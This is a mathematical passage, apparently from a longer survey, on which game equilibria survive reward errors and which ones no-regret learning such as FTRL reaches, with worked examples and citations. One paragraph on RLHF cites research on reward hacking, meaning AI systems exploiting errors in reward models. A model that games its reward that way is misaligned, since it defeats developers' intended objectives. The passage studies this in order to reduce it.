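In a game, the position of the marble is the profile of actions, the tray is the set $X$ of available profiles, and the push is the combined gradient $v(x^*)$. Two cones describe the geometry. The tangent cone contains the directions in which the marble can move:

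$$TC(x^*) = \text{closure of } \{ z : x^* + tz \in X \text{ for some } t > 0 \}.$$

In a corner of the tray, it is the quarter-turn of directions between the two sides. The polar cone contains the pushes that cannot set the marble moving, because they make at least a right angle with every direction in the tangent cone:

$$PC(x^*) = \{ y : \langle y, z \rangle \le 0 \text{ for all } z \in TC(x^*) \}.$$

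In a corner, the polar cone is the opposite quarter-turn, which points out of the tray. At any equilibrium, the gradient lies in the polar cone. Lotidis and colleagues' theorem states that the equilibrium is robust when the gradient lies strictly inside it. More exactly, these three statements are equivalent:

1. $x^*$ is a strategically robust equilibrium.
2. For some $m > 0$, $\langle v(x^*), z \rangle \le -m\|z\|$ for every $z$ in the tangent cone.
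3. $v(x^*)$ lies in the interior of the polar cone.

Statement 2 means that a short move away from the equilibrium lowers the payoff by at least $m$ per unit of distance. The largest such $m$ is the margin of the equilibrium.

To see that statement 1 implies statement 2, suppose $x^*$ is an equilibrium but no positive $m$ works. The directions of length one in the tangent cone form a closed and bounded set, so the rate of loss must be zero along one of them, $z$. No player can gain to first order at an equilibrium, so every player's share of that rate is zero, and some player $i$ can move in a direction $z_i$ without a first-order loss. If we add a small linear bonus to that player's payoff for moving in direction $z_i$, the slope error is only the size of the bonus, but the player gains by moving. (If $z_i$ lies on the edge of the cone and the player cannot move exactly along it, a nearby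 direction works.) Games arbitrarily close to the original therefore lack this equilibrium, which contradicts statement 1.

Next, statement 2 implies statement 3. Adding any vector of size $\varepsilon < m$ to $v(x^*)$ changes the rate in direction $z$ by at most $\varepsilon\|z\|$, so the new rate is at most $-(m - \varepsilon)\|z\|$, which is still negative. Every vector within $\varepsilon$ of $v(x^*)$ therefore lies in the polar cone, so $v(x^*)$ is in the cone's interior.

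Finally, statement 3 implies statement 1. If the polar cone contains every vector within $\varepsilon$ of $v(x^*)$, then any game less than $\varepsilon$ from the original has a gradient at $x^*$ in the cone's interior. Each player then loses at a positive rate in every direction it can move. For short enough moves, this loss outweighs any effect of curvature, so no player gains from a small deviation.

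The proof also shows that the equilibrium survives every slope error below $m$. A bonus slightly steeper than $m$ in the worst direction destroys it. The limit is the full margin, rather than half the margin as for payoff errors in finite games, because a slope error already measures the error in the payoff difference between a player's own actions. In the game $u(x) = x$, the margin at $x = 1$ is 1, and the exponential error, which has a slope error of 2, destroys the equilibrium.

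Optimisation theory has a counterpart for a single decision-maker, the sharp minimum, which goes back to Boris Polyak. A sharp minimum is a point from which a function rises at least in proportion to distance. Domínguez Corella (2026), in *On the geometry of sharp minima*, proves that a point remains the unique minimum under every linear tilt with slope below $\gamma$ if and only if the function rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance. The point then also survives every other change whose slope stays below $\gamma$, so one only needs to check linear tilts.

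Sharp optima are common when payoffs are linear. A linear program maximises or minimises a linear function over a region with flat sides, and *On the convergence of mirror descent beyond stochastic convex programming* (2017) points out that a generic linear program has a sharp solution. Exceptions occur, for example, when the function is constant along one side of the region, but an arbitrarily small change to the function removes them.

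### Four positions an equilibrium can occupy

Lotidis and colleagues distinguish four kinds of equilibrium: those in the interior, those on a flat part of the boundary, those at a corner that are not robust, and those at a corner that are. A small example produces all four. Two agents each choose what share of their time, $x_i$ between 0 and 1, to spend checking their own work. Agent $i$ receives a payoff of $b_i x_i - x_i^2/2$, where $b_i$ sets the benefit of checking, so the slope of the payoff is $b_i - x_i$. Suppose a reward error lowers both agents' slopes by 0.01.

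| Benefits $(b_1, b_2)$ | Equilibrium | Gradient there | Position | Equilibrium after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | Interior | (0.49, 0.49) |
| (2, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) | Flat side | (1, 0.49) |
| (2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | Corner, not robust | (1, 0.99) |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Corner, robust | (1, 1) |

In the interior, the agents can move in every direction, so the polar cone contains only the zero vector, and any error in the payoff gradient takes it outside the cone. On the flat side, the cone is a single ray pointing straight out of the square. The first agent has a strict incentive to stay at 1, but the second can still move either way.

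At the corner (1, 1), the polar cone contains every vector whose coordinates are all zero or more. With benefits of 2 and 1, the gradient (1, 0) lies on the edge of this cone. The second agent's slope is zero at full checking, so even a slight reduction in the slope makes it check less. With benefits of 2 and 2, the gradient (1, 1) is inside the cone, with a margin of 1.

If a set of actions has no corners, it has no robust equilibria. Suppose an agent steers a drone by choosing a point in a disc. The point's direction from the centre sets the heading, and its distance from the centre sets the speed. If the reward rises steadily towards the east, the best point is the easternmost one. An error that turns the gradient by one degree also moves the best point one degree around the edge. The agent has a strong incentive to keep to full speed, but a small change of heading barely reduces its reward.

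### Finite games as a special case

In a finite game, a player's set of mixed strategies does have corners, namely the pure strategies. The gradient $v_i$ is the list of payoffs that player $i$ would get from each action. Suppose the players are at a pure profile $a^*$, and player $i$ shifts probability $z_b$ from its equilibrium action to each other action $b$. Its payoff changes by

$$\sum_{b \ne a_i^*} z_b \left[ u_i(b; a^*_{-i}) - u_i(a^*) \right].$$

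This is negative for every shift exactly when every bracket is negative, which is the definition of a strict equilibrium. The smallest loss per unit of probability shifted is the margin from the payoff table. At a mixed equilibrium, a player can shift probability between equally good actions without lowering their payoff, so by the theorem, only the strict equilibria survive again.

Mertikopoulos and Zhou (2016) had already used this property of strict equilibria to define "sharp" equilibria in continuous games, in *Learning in games with continuous action sets and unknown payoff functions*. An equilibrium $x^*$ is sharp if $\langle v(x^*), z \rangle$ is negative for every nonzero $z$ in the tangent cone, which amounts to statement 2 of the theorem. They observed that sharp equilibria occur only at corners and are isolated, with no other equilibrium nearby. Lotidis and colleagues add that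 these are the equilibria that survive every small change to the game.

### Which games have robust equilibria

Lotidis and colleagues list several classes of games in which all but a measure-zero set of instances have robust equilibria, citing earlier work without giving a proof. One class is nonatomic, non-splittable routing games, which model traffic on congested networks. Their cost functions can be any increasing functions. Another is Markov potential games, in which agents act over many steps and a single function tracks how a change in any agent's policy affects that agent's return. This class is the most relevant to AI training because it includes teams of agents that share one reward.

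The list also includes Cournot oligopolies, in which firms choose how much to produce, provided that the firms have little or no power over the price. If the price is fixed at 5 and a unit costs 3 to make, each extra unit earns 2, so a firm produces as much as it can, and its choice survives any slope error below 2. If instead two firms' output lowers the price to $10 - q_1 - q_2$ and a unit costs 1, the slope of the first firm's profit is $9 - 2q_1 - q_2$, and in equilibrium each firm produces 3, well inside its range. This equilibrium is not robust, because each firm produces 2.9 if the reward overstates the unit cost as 1.3. Games with sufficiently close slopes have no robust equilibrium either, because all their equilibria lie near this interior point.

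A designer therefore cannot expect a small adjustment to an arbitrary continuous game to give it a robust equilibrium. Even in classes where almost all games have one, the errors in the reward may be larger than the equilibrium can survive.

### Robustness against small deviations only

Lotidis and colleagues prove their theorem for local equilibria, at which no player gains by a small enough deviation. They chose these because a continuous game may have no global equilibrium when payoffs are not concave, as is usual in machine learning. If each player's payoff is concave in its own action, every local equilibrium is also global.

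Without concavity, a locally robust equilibrium can still be a poor choice for the player. Suppose a single player chooses $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives $3x^2 - x$. The slope at $x = 0$ is $-1$, so $x = 0$ is a robust local equilibrium with margin 1. Yet the player would gain 2 by switching to $x = 1$. The debate safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch needs a global equilibrium, so local robustness would not be enough.

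An error below the margin can also shrink the range of deviations that lower the agent's payoff. In the same example, every deviation smaller than $1/3$ lowers the payoff. If an error in the reward adds $0.9x$, the payoff becomes $3x^2 - 0.1x$. The choice $x = 0$ is still a local equilibrium, as the theorem guarantees, but any deviation beyond $1/30$ now raises the payoff. An agent that explores with steps of 0.1 would stay at 0 under the original reward but leave under the new one.

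A stronger condition gives a global guarantee. Suppose every deviation by a single player, however large, lowers that player's payoff by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance. Then Domínguez Corella's result, applied to each player with the others' actions fixed, shows that the profile remains a global equilibrium under every slope error below $\gamma$. Checking this condition requires knowing the payoffs across each player's whole range of actions, whereas the local margin depends only on gradients at the equilibrium.

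### Accurate scores do not imply accurate slopes

A reward model can have badly wrong slopes even when its scores are accurate. If its error is $0.001 \sin(10{,}000x)$, no score is off by more than 0.001, but the slope is off by up to 10. Testing only the scores therefore cannot show that an equilibrium will survive when agents have continuous actions.

The same gap arises in methods for training robots and other controllers. In deterministic policy gradient methods, one network, the critic, predicts the return from each action, and another, the actor, shifts its action in the direction that raises the prediction. The actor uses only the critic's slope, although developers usually train the critic to predict values. In *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020) showed that the error in the actor's update is at most a constant times the critic's average slope error at the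 actions taken. They also trained critics to match slopes as well as values. On simulated robot tasks, their agents learned at least as fast as agents trained with the standard methods they compared. Matching values still helped, because training on slopes alone tended to get stuck in degenerate solutions.

Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, show the problem in a single-state setting. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1 and receives a reward of 1 if the number falls in a narrow band around 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The critic's predictions varied irregularly across the range, so the slopes the actor followed were noisy and unstable. In Na and Lee's method, the critic averages over random variations of the agent's future actions. The method estimates the direction of improvement from values at nearby actions, without differentiating the critic.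 This improved results in most of the environments where they tested it with discrete rewards.

The gap is narrower for agents that randomise over a finite list of outputs, as a language model does. If every output's score is within $\delta$ of the intended one, then, as in the stag hunt, the slope from shifting probability between two outputs is within $2\delta$ of the intended slope. But this requires accurate scores for every output, and developers usually measure how often the reward model ranks pairs of outputs correctly, which is a weaker test.

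*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to score well with a reward model. It proves that a reward model can rank every pair of outputs correctly and still leave the training objective almost flat, if it gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the language model is likely to produce. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores. For two equally likely outputs, shrinking the gap between their scores from 1 to 0.001 cuts the variance by a factor of a million and raises this lower bound on training time by a factor of 100. In terms of equilibria, a correct ranking keeps the best output best, but the margin may be so small that a slight further error reverses the ranking.

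A steep slope in the training reward does not guarantee safety either, because the steepness may itself be an error. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models in RLHF tended to be more accurate where the gradient of the training objective was smaller, and that steering training towards these flatter regions reduced the exploitation of reward errors. Those gradients are with respect to the language model's weights, while the margin of an equilibrium concerns actions, so the finding does not mean that equilibria with large margins are suspect. But a designer who measures a large margin in the training game still needs separate evidence that the slopes that produce it match the intended ones.

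## Which equilibria no-regret learning reaches under noisy feedback

An equilibrium that survives reward errors can serve as a training target only if training reaches it. Agents that learn from their own rewards may cycle forever instead of settling at an equilibrium. When they do settle despite noisy feedback, it is mostly at equilibria that survive small payoff errors. The equilibria where agents settle and those that survive such errors are the same in almost all finite games, but they match less closely in games with continuous actions.

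### What low regret guarantees

Suppose every player's average regret over $T$ rounds is at most $\varepsilon$. Pick one of those rounds at random, and let $a$ be the combination of actions in it. Then for every player $i$ and every fixed action $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(b; a_{-i})] \le \mathbb{E}[u_i(a)] + \varepsilon.$$

This is the definition of regret divided by $T$. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) explains that it makes the record of play an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which is exact when $\varepsilon$ is zero. Coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium because it allows the players' actions to be correlated.

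The no-regret condition is weak enough to permit strictly dominated actions. Suppose two agents exchange files every round. Each earns 1 if both use the same format, A or B, and an extra 0.1 if it compresses its own file, whatever the other does. Sending an uncompressed file is therefore strictly dominated by sending the same file compressed. Now suppose both agents alternate between A and B in step and never compress. Each earns 1 per round. The best fixed action in hindsight is to compress and stay with one format, which would match the other agent half the time and earn an average of 0.6 per round. Both agents therefore have negative regret, even though they choose a dominated action in every round.

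*No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* (2012) showed that coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, and concluded that convergence to this set often reveals very little about what players will do. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) constructs no-regret algorithms that converge quickly to such an equilibrium, with every agent playing a dominated action in every period. Follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL) avoids this failure. *On the Robustness of Learning in Games with Stochastically Perturbed Payoff Observations* (Bravo and Mertikopoulos, 2014) proved that in a continuous-time version of FTRL, the probability of playing a dominated action goes to zero however noisy the payoffs are.

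In two-player zero-sum games, low regret also guarantees that the players' average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria, a known result restated in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026). But developers usually deploy the strategies agents have at the end of training, not their averages over the whole run, and these final strategies may not converge.

### No simple rule reaches equilibrium in every game

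A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's adjustments may depend on its own payoff function and the other players' strategies, but not on their payoff functions. FTRL is uncoupled, as is any training method in which each agent receives only its own reward. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled rule converges to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one Nash equilibrium. Their theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to the current strategies.

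One of their examples has three players in a circle, each choosing between two actions and wanting to differ from the next player. Player $i$ earns $a_i$ for choosing the first action when the next player chooses the second, 1 for the reverse, and 0 if the two match. When every $a_i$ is 1, the only equilibrium is that everyone chooses each action half the time. If $a_3$ rises slightly, the only change in the equilibrium is that player 1 chooses the first action a little more often, which keeps player 3 indifferent between the two actions.

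Player 1's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule moves player 1 in the same way in both. If the rule converges in the changed game, player 1 must be at rest at the new equilibrium, and therefore also at that point in the original game. This holds for every small change in $a_3$, so player 1's rate of change near the original equilibrium does not depend on player 1's own probability. By the same argument, each of the other players' rates does not depend on that player's own probability.

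The diagonal entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of these rates, are therefore all zero. The theorem requires learning to converge from nearby at an exponential rate, which happens only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. This is impossible here because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, which is zero.

The other example has continuous actions, and its equilibrium is strict. Two players choose points in a disc, and each loses the squared distance between its point and a target that depends on the other's choice. In equilibrium, both choose the centre. Any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff, but the payoff has zero slope at the centre, so the equilibrium is not robust. The same impossibility holds here.

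Some uncoupled rules do converge in special families of games, including two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, also showed that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium with probability 1 whenever one exists. Remembering only the current period is not enough in general, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) note in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*. Such procedures are essentially searches, which can be slow. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that simple learning rules will not generally find an equilibrium quickly if even a centralised algorithm cannot compute one efficiently.

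### Stable and attracting equilibria

A learning rule that fails in some games may still reliably reach certain equilibria when it starts near them. An equilibrium $x^*$ is stable if, for every neighbourhood $U$ of it, there is a neighbourhood $U'$ such that learning that starts in $U'$ never leaves $U$. It is attracting if learning converges to it from every starting point in some neighbourhood. It is asymptotically stable if it is both stable and attracting. Under continuous-time FTRL, the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies is stable but not attracting, because strategies that start nearby circle it without getting closer.

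Under noisy feedback, a run of misleading payoffs can permanently drive agents away from any equilibrium, so stability needs a weaker definition. Giannou and colleagues call an equilibrium stochastically asymptotically stable if, for any failure probability $\alpha > 0$, learning that starts close enough to it stays nearby and converges to it with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

### Why only strict equilibria are stable in finite games

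The first results of this kind came from biology. In the replicator dynamics, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, each type in a population grows at a rate equal to its advantage over the average:

$$\dot x_a = x_a \left[ v_a(x) - \sum_b x_b v_b(x) \right].$$

Here $x_a$ is the share of type $a$ and $v_a(x)$ its payoff. Multiplicative weights in continuous time follows the same equation, with $x_a$ as the probability of action $a$. If both players in the stag hunt hunt stag with probability $p$, it becomes

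$$\dot p = p(1-p)(4p - 3).$$

As in discrete rounds, $3/4$ is the dividing line, so both strict equilibria attract nearby starts and the mixed one repels these.

Evolutionary game theorists knew that strict equilibria are exactly the asymptotically stable points of the replicator dynamics with a separate population for each player. Earlier work had also shown that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under FTRL in continuous time with perfect feedback. In *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved the harder half, that only strict equilibria can be asymptotically stable under any FTRL dynamics in this setting. They assume that every action that is a best response at an equilibrium has positive probability there, which is true of all equilibria in almost all finite games.

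Their proof tracks the players' scores instead of their strategies. An action's score grows at a rate equal to its payoff, which depends on the other players' strategies but not on the player's own scores. The diagonal of the Jacobian is therefore zero, as in Hart and Mas-Colell's example. As a result, a set of starting scores may change shape during learning, but its volume stays the same.

Suppose a fully mixed equilibrium were asymptotically stable. Only one set of scores produces the equilibrium strategies, apart from adding a constant to all of a player's scores, which does not change that player's strategy. A region of starting scores would therefore have to shrink to that point, which is impossible because the dynamics preserve volume. If only some actions have positive probability at the equilibrium, the same argument applies to the smaller game that contains just those actions.

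Learning can still reach strict equilibria under noisy feedback because the strategies can converge even as the gap between the scores grows without limit. Under multiplicative weights, a hunter whose stag score leads by 10 hunts stag 99.995% of the time. Doubling the lead to 20 raises this only to 99.9999998%.

### Noise that averages out and errors that must fade

Real agents learn in discrete rounds from imperfect feedback, where volume arguments no longer apply. Giannou and colleagues therefore needed a different proof. They write the feedback in round $n$ as

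$$\hat v_n = v(x_n) + Z_n + b_n,$$

where $Z_n$ is the noise and $b_n$ the systematic error, or bias. Let $B_n$ bound the size of the bias, let $M_n^2$ bound the average squared size of the feedback, and let $\gamma_n$ be the learning rate. Strict equilibria are stochastically asymptotically stable if

$$B_n \to 0, \qquad \sum_n \gamma_n B_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_n \gamma_n^2 M_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first two conditions require the bias to vanish fast enough that its total effect, weighted by the learning rates, is finite. A grader that overscores every hare by half a point violates both, however small the learning rates are, because FTRL requires their sum to be infinite. The condition on noise is milder, since the noise need not shrink as long as the learning rates shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum.

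The conditions come from a bound on the distance to equilibrium. Giannou and colleagues measure distance with a function $F$ of the scores, which is zero only when the scores produce the equilibrium strategies. In outline,

$$F_{n+1} \le F_0 + \sum_{k=0}^{n} \gamma_k(\text{drift}_k + \text{noise}_k + \text{bias}_k) + C\sum_{k=0}^{n} \gamma_k^2 \|\hat v_k\|^2,$$

where $C$ is a constant. Near a strict equilibrium the drift is negative, because the equilibrium actions earn more than the others. The other terms can push agents away. To keep them near the equilibrium, the proof gives the starting distance and each of the three unwanted sums a quarter of the permitted distance. The three conditions, with small enough learning rates, make all three sums stay within this allowance with high probability. The drift then does the rest.

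To prove the converse, Giannou and colleagues assume that at every mixed equilibrium, some player sometimes observes clearly different payoffs for two actions they play with positive probability. Such an observation changes that player's strategy noticeably, so play cannot stay arbitrarily close to the equilibrium with high probability. Mixed equilibria are therefore unstable under the formal definition, but the proof only shows that play leaves neighbourhoods that are small compared with a single learning step.

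In almost all finite games, an equilibrium is stochastically asymptotically stable under FTRL exactly when it is strict, the same condition that makes it survive every small payoff error. This remains true for agents that see only the payoff of the action they took. Such an agent can estimate the payoff of every action by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of the action it took and recording zero for the others. For example, a hunter who hunts stag 80% of the time and receives 4 each time records $4/0.8 = 5$ for stag in those rounds and zero in the other 20%, which averages to 4.

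These entries become very large for rarely played actions, so each agent must also choose at random among all its actions a small share $\varepsilon_n$ of the time. Because the other agents experiment too, the estimates reflect play that differs slightly from their intended strategies. The resulting bias is proportional to $\varepsilon_n$, so $\varepsilon_n$ must shrink toward zero. If $\gamma_n$ shrinks like $1/n^p$ and $\varepsilon_n$ like $1/n^q$, the conditions hold when $p + q > 1$ and $2p - q > 1$, for instance with $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.35$.

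Noise can also act like a systematic error, depending on what it affects. Bravo and Mertikopoulos contrast noise in the payoffs agents observe with the random shocks of biological models, such as weather, which directly affect the growth of each type. The strict equilibria of the original game remain stable at any level of observation noise, but under biological shocks the stable points are the strict equilibria of a modified game.

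### Robust equilibria attract FTRL in continuous games

Lotidis and colleagues proved the corresponding convergence result for continuous actions. In their basic setting, each agent observes its payoff gradient plus noise that averages to zero and rarely takes extreme values. Let $x^*$ be a strategically robust equilibrium and choose any failure probability $\alpha > 0$. If the learning rate $\gamma$ is constant and small enough, there is a neighbourhood of $x^*$ from which learning converges to it with high probability:

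$$\mathbb{P}\left( \lim_{t \to \infty} x_t = x^* \right) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

This holds for every regularizer in the FTRL family, but the theorem does not specify how small the learning rate or the neighbourhood must be in a given game.

A constant learning rate violates the earlier condition on noise, because the sum of its squares over all steps is infinite. Lotidis and colleagues study constant rates because they are common in practice, and large models train at effectively constant rates for long stretches.

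The stag hunt shows what the theorem requires. Let both hunters use multiplicative weights with $\gamma = 1$ and, for now, observe exact average payoffs. Stag's lead over hare is the logarithm of the odds of hunting stag, and each round adds $4p - 3$ to it, where $p$ is the other hunter's probability of hunting stag. Starting on either side of $3/4$ gives:

| Round | Start at 80% stag | Start at 70% stag |
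|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 83.0% | 65.6% |
| 2 | 87.1% | 56.8% |
| 3 | 91.6% | 38.8% |
| 4 | 95.5% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 98.0% | 1.2% |
| 6 | 99.2% | 0.07% |

Play can move towards stag even if only one hunter starts above $3/4$. If one starts at 90% and the other at 65%, the first drops to 86% in the next round because its partner is below $3/4$, while the second rises to 77%. Both are then above $3/4$, so both move towards stag.

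When each hunter sees only what the other did, stag's lead rises by $\gamma$ if the other hunted stag and falls by $3\gamma$ if the other hunted hare. If both start with an 80% probability of hunting stag, there is a 36% chance that at least one hunts hare in the first round. If one does, the other's probability of hunting stag falls to 17% with $\gamma = 1$, to 74.8% with $\gamma = 0.1$, and only to 79.5% with $\gamma = 0.01$. A small learning rate therefore prevents a few unlucky rounds from deciding the outcome. Starting closer to the equilibrium also helps. Even with $\gamma = 1$, a hunter who starts at 99% drops only to 83% after seeing the other hunt hare once.

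### Scores that drift into a cone

At a robust equilibrium, the payoff falls at a positive rate in every direction that the agents can move. Payoff gradients vary continuously, so the same holds throughout a neighbourhood. Lotidis and colleagues enclose all the available directions in a cone that finitely many vectors $z$ generate, chosen so that the payoff also falls along each of these. In the stag hunt, one such vector shifts a hunter's probability from stag to hare. For each vector, let $s_t = \langle y_t, z \rangle$ measure how strongly the accumulated scores $y_t$ favour moving in direction $z$. In the stag hunt it is minus stag's lead. If $U_k$ is the noise in round $k$, then

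$$s_{t+1} = s_1 + \gamma \sum_{k=1}^{t} \langle v(x_k) + U_k, z \rangle.$$

While play stays near the equilibrium, each $\langle v(x_k), z \rangle$ is at most $-c$ for some $c > 0$, so the payoff gradients lower $s_t$ at least in proportion to $t$. The noise tends to cancel, and its total typically grows only like the square root of $t$. With high probability it never adds more than $c(\gamma t)^\mu$ to $s_{t+1}$, for some power $\mu$ between $1/2$ and 1. If $s_1$ is below $-M - c$, then

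$$s_{t+1} < -M - c\left[ 1 + \gamma t - (\gamma t)^\mu \right] < -M.$$

The last step holds because $(\gamma t)^\mu$ is below 1 when $\gamma t$ is below 1, and is at most $\gamma t$ otherwise. If $M$ is large enough, scores below $-M$ in all these directions keep play inside the neighbourhood, which guarantees the drift in the next round. The scores therefore keep moving deeper into a cone where the equilibrium actions have the highest scores, and the choice rule brings play to $x^*$.

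If two stag hunters each play stag with probability above 90% for 1,000 rounds with $\gamma = 0.1$, stag's lead grows by at least 60 on average, while noise typically changes it by less than 4.

The argument also works for agents that observe only their realised payoffs. Each agent shifts its action by a small distance $r_t$ in a random direction and estimates the slope from the payoff that results. Take the payoff $u(x) = x$, an action of 0.5 and a shift of 0.1. Moving up yields 0.6, which the agent divides by 0.1 to get an estimate of 6. Moving down yields 0.4, and because the direction was negative, the estimate is $-4$. The two average to 1, the correct slope. (Near the edge of the available range, the agent first moves slightly inwards so that both shifts are possible.)

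Shrinking the shift reduces the bias from curved payoffs but makes individual estimates larger and noisier. Lotidis and colleagues prove that if the learning rate is small and constant and $r_t$ shrinks like $1/t^p$, with $p$ between 0 and $1/2$, play that starts close enough again converges with probability at least $1 - \alpha$.

The bias still has to vanish here, but its total need not be finite. With $p = 1/4$, a bias of exactly $r_t = 1/t^{1/4}$ adds up to about 1,330 after 10,000 rounds, and the sum keeps growing. The drift adds up to $10{,}000c$ over the same rounds and grows faster, so it eventually exceeds the total bias. The total from a permanent error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as the drift's does, so whether the equilibrium still attracts learning depends on whether the error or the drift is larger.

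### How fast learning converges

The rate depends on the regularizer. Lotidis and colleagues derive it for sets of actions with flat sides and for regularizers of the form $h(x) = \sum_j \theta(x_j)$. Whenever play converges to a robust equilibrium, they show that

$$\|x_t - x^*\| = \phi(-\Theta(t)),$$

where $\Theta(t)$ stands for a quantity that grows in proportion to $t$. The function $\phi$ is the inverse of the derivative $\theta'$, or zero where no inverse exists because the argument is too low. Three regularizers give very different rates:

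| $\theta(x)$ | $\phi(z)$ for negative $z$ | Distance to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| $x \log x$ (multiplicative weights) | $e^{z-1}$ | Shrinks geometrically |
| $-2\sqrt{x}$ | $1/z^2$ | Shrinks like $1/t^2$ |
| $x^2/2$ (Euclidean) | 0 | Reaches zero after finitely many rounds |

In the stag hunt, the margin determines the geometric rate of convergence. When $\gamma = 1$, stag's lead grows by about 1 per round near the equilibrium where both hunt stag, so the probability of hunting hare shrinks by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ each round. Near the equilibrium where both hunt hare, the margin is 3, so the probability of hunting stag shrinks by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$ each round. Play therefore converges faster near the equilibrium that is worse for both hunters, which also tolerates larger payoff errors.

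Similar rates hold for some other algorithms. *The concentration game* (2026) finds geometric decay near strict equilibria in self-play with a form of regret matching, which favours actions that would have done better in the past.

Reducing the learning rate over time slows convergence sharply. With a constant $\gamma = 0.1$, stag's lead near the equilibrium grows by about 1,000 in 10,000 rounds. With $\gamma_t = 1/t$ it grows by only about 10, so the chance of hunting hare is still on the order of one in 20,000. Bravo and Mertikopoulos found that, under noise, a large constant rate speeds up convergence to a strict equilibrium, but a rate that falls like $1/\sqrt{t}$ gives the best guarantee on regret. An agent needs to be more cautious when its surroundings may keep changing than when it is approaching a fixed target.

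### Why projected gradient ascent may never settle

The convergence guarantee depends on how the algorithm uses past feedback. Projected gradient ascent moves the current action along the observed slope and, if the result is outside the available range, replaces it with the nearest available point. This is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that update the current action instead of a running total of feedback. FTRL with a Euclidean regularizer uses the same projection to choose an action but keeps the running total unprojected.

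Lotidis and colleagues compare the two on the payoff $u(x) = x$ with $x$ between 0 and 1, where $x = 1$ is a robust equilibrium with slope 1. The example works with noise of $+2$ or $-2$, which makes the observed slope 3 or $-1$ with equal probability. They describe noise of $+1$ or $-1$, but that would make the observed slope 2 or 0, which never pushes the agent away from 1.

With a learning rate of $\gamma = 0.1$, an agent at $x = 1$ that uses projected gradient ascent moves back to 0.9 with probability 1/2. Otherwise the observed slope is 3, and the projection keeps the agent at 1 and discards the excess, which therefore can't offset the next bad observation. The agent keeps returning to 1 but never settles there. In the long run it spends about 46% of rounds exactly at 1, and its average distance from 1 is about 0.12. A learning rate of 0.01 cuts this distance to about 0.012, so the failure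 to settle matters little if being near the equilibrium is good enough.

FTRL's running total keeps accumulating after it passes 1, and any total above 1 gives the action $x = 1$. After 1,000 rounds the total is around 100, with typical random variation of about 6. An occasional observed slope of $-1$ lowers the total by only 0.1, and with probability 1 the action eventually stays at 1 permanently.

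The two approaches coincide for steep regularizers such as entropy, whose slope becomes infinite at the edge of the available range. Algorithms that use these regularizers approach the edge without reaching it, so they never have any excess to discard.

### Whether learning can settle at other equilibria

Lotidis and colleagues show that if FTRL converges with perfect gradient feedback, its limit is always an equilibrium. They also show that with a constant learning rate and independent noise of a fixed size in every round, FTRL has zero probability of converging to an equilibrium in the interior of the set of actions. For FTRL to converge there, its scores would have to settle, up to constants that don't affect the actions, but the noise keeps changing them by amounts that do not shrink.

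On the boundary, the answer can depend on the regularizer. Lotidis and colleagues take a single player who chooses $x$ between 0 and 1 and receives

$$u(x) = -\tfrac{3}{4}x^{4/3}.$$

The unique best choice is $x = 0$, but the equilibrium is not robust because the slope of the payoff, $-x^{1/3}$, is zero there. If the learning rate is below 1 and the noise in each round is standard normal, then from any starting point FTRL converges to 0 with probability 1 under the regularizer $-2\sqrt{x}$, but with probability 0 under the entropic regularizer $x \log x$.

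To see why, let $z$ be the score with its sign reversed, so that $x$ approaches 0 as $z$ grows. Noise moves $z$ up and down at random, while the payoff slope pushes it up by $\gamma x^{1/3}$ per round. For large $z$, the regularizer $-2\sqrt{x}$ gives $x = 1/z^2$ and a push of $\gamma z^{-2/3}$, while the entropic regularizer gives $x = e^{-z-1}$ and a push of $\gamma e^{-(z+1)/3}$. At $z = 100$, the two pushes are about $0.046\gamma$ and $2 \times 10^{-15}\gamma$.

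A classical result by Lamperti on random walks gives a threshold for the push near $\gamma^2/(2z)$. If the push stays clearly above this threshold, $z$ tends to infinity, but if it stays below, $z$ keeps returning to moderate values and $x$ keeps moving away from 0. For large $z$, the first regularizer's push is above the threshold and the second's is below it. Even under the entropic regularizer, these returns become rare, and the share of rounds in which $x$ is noticeably above 0 shrinks to zero.

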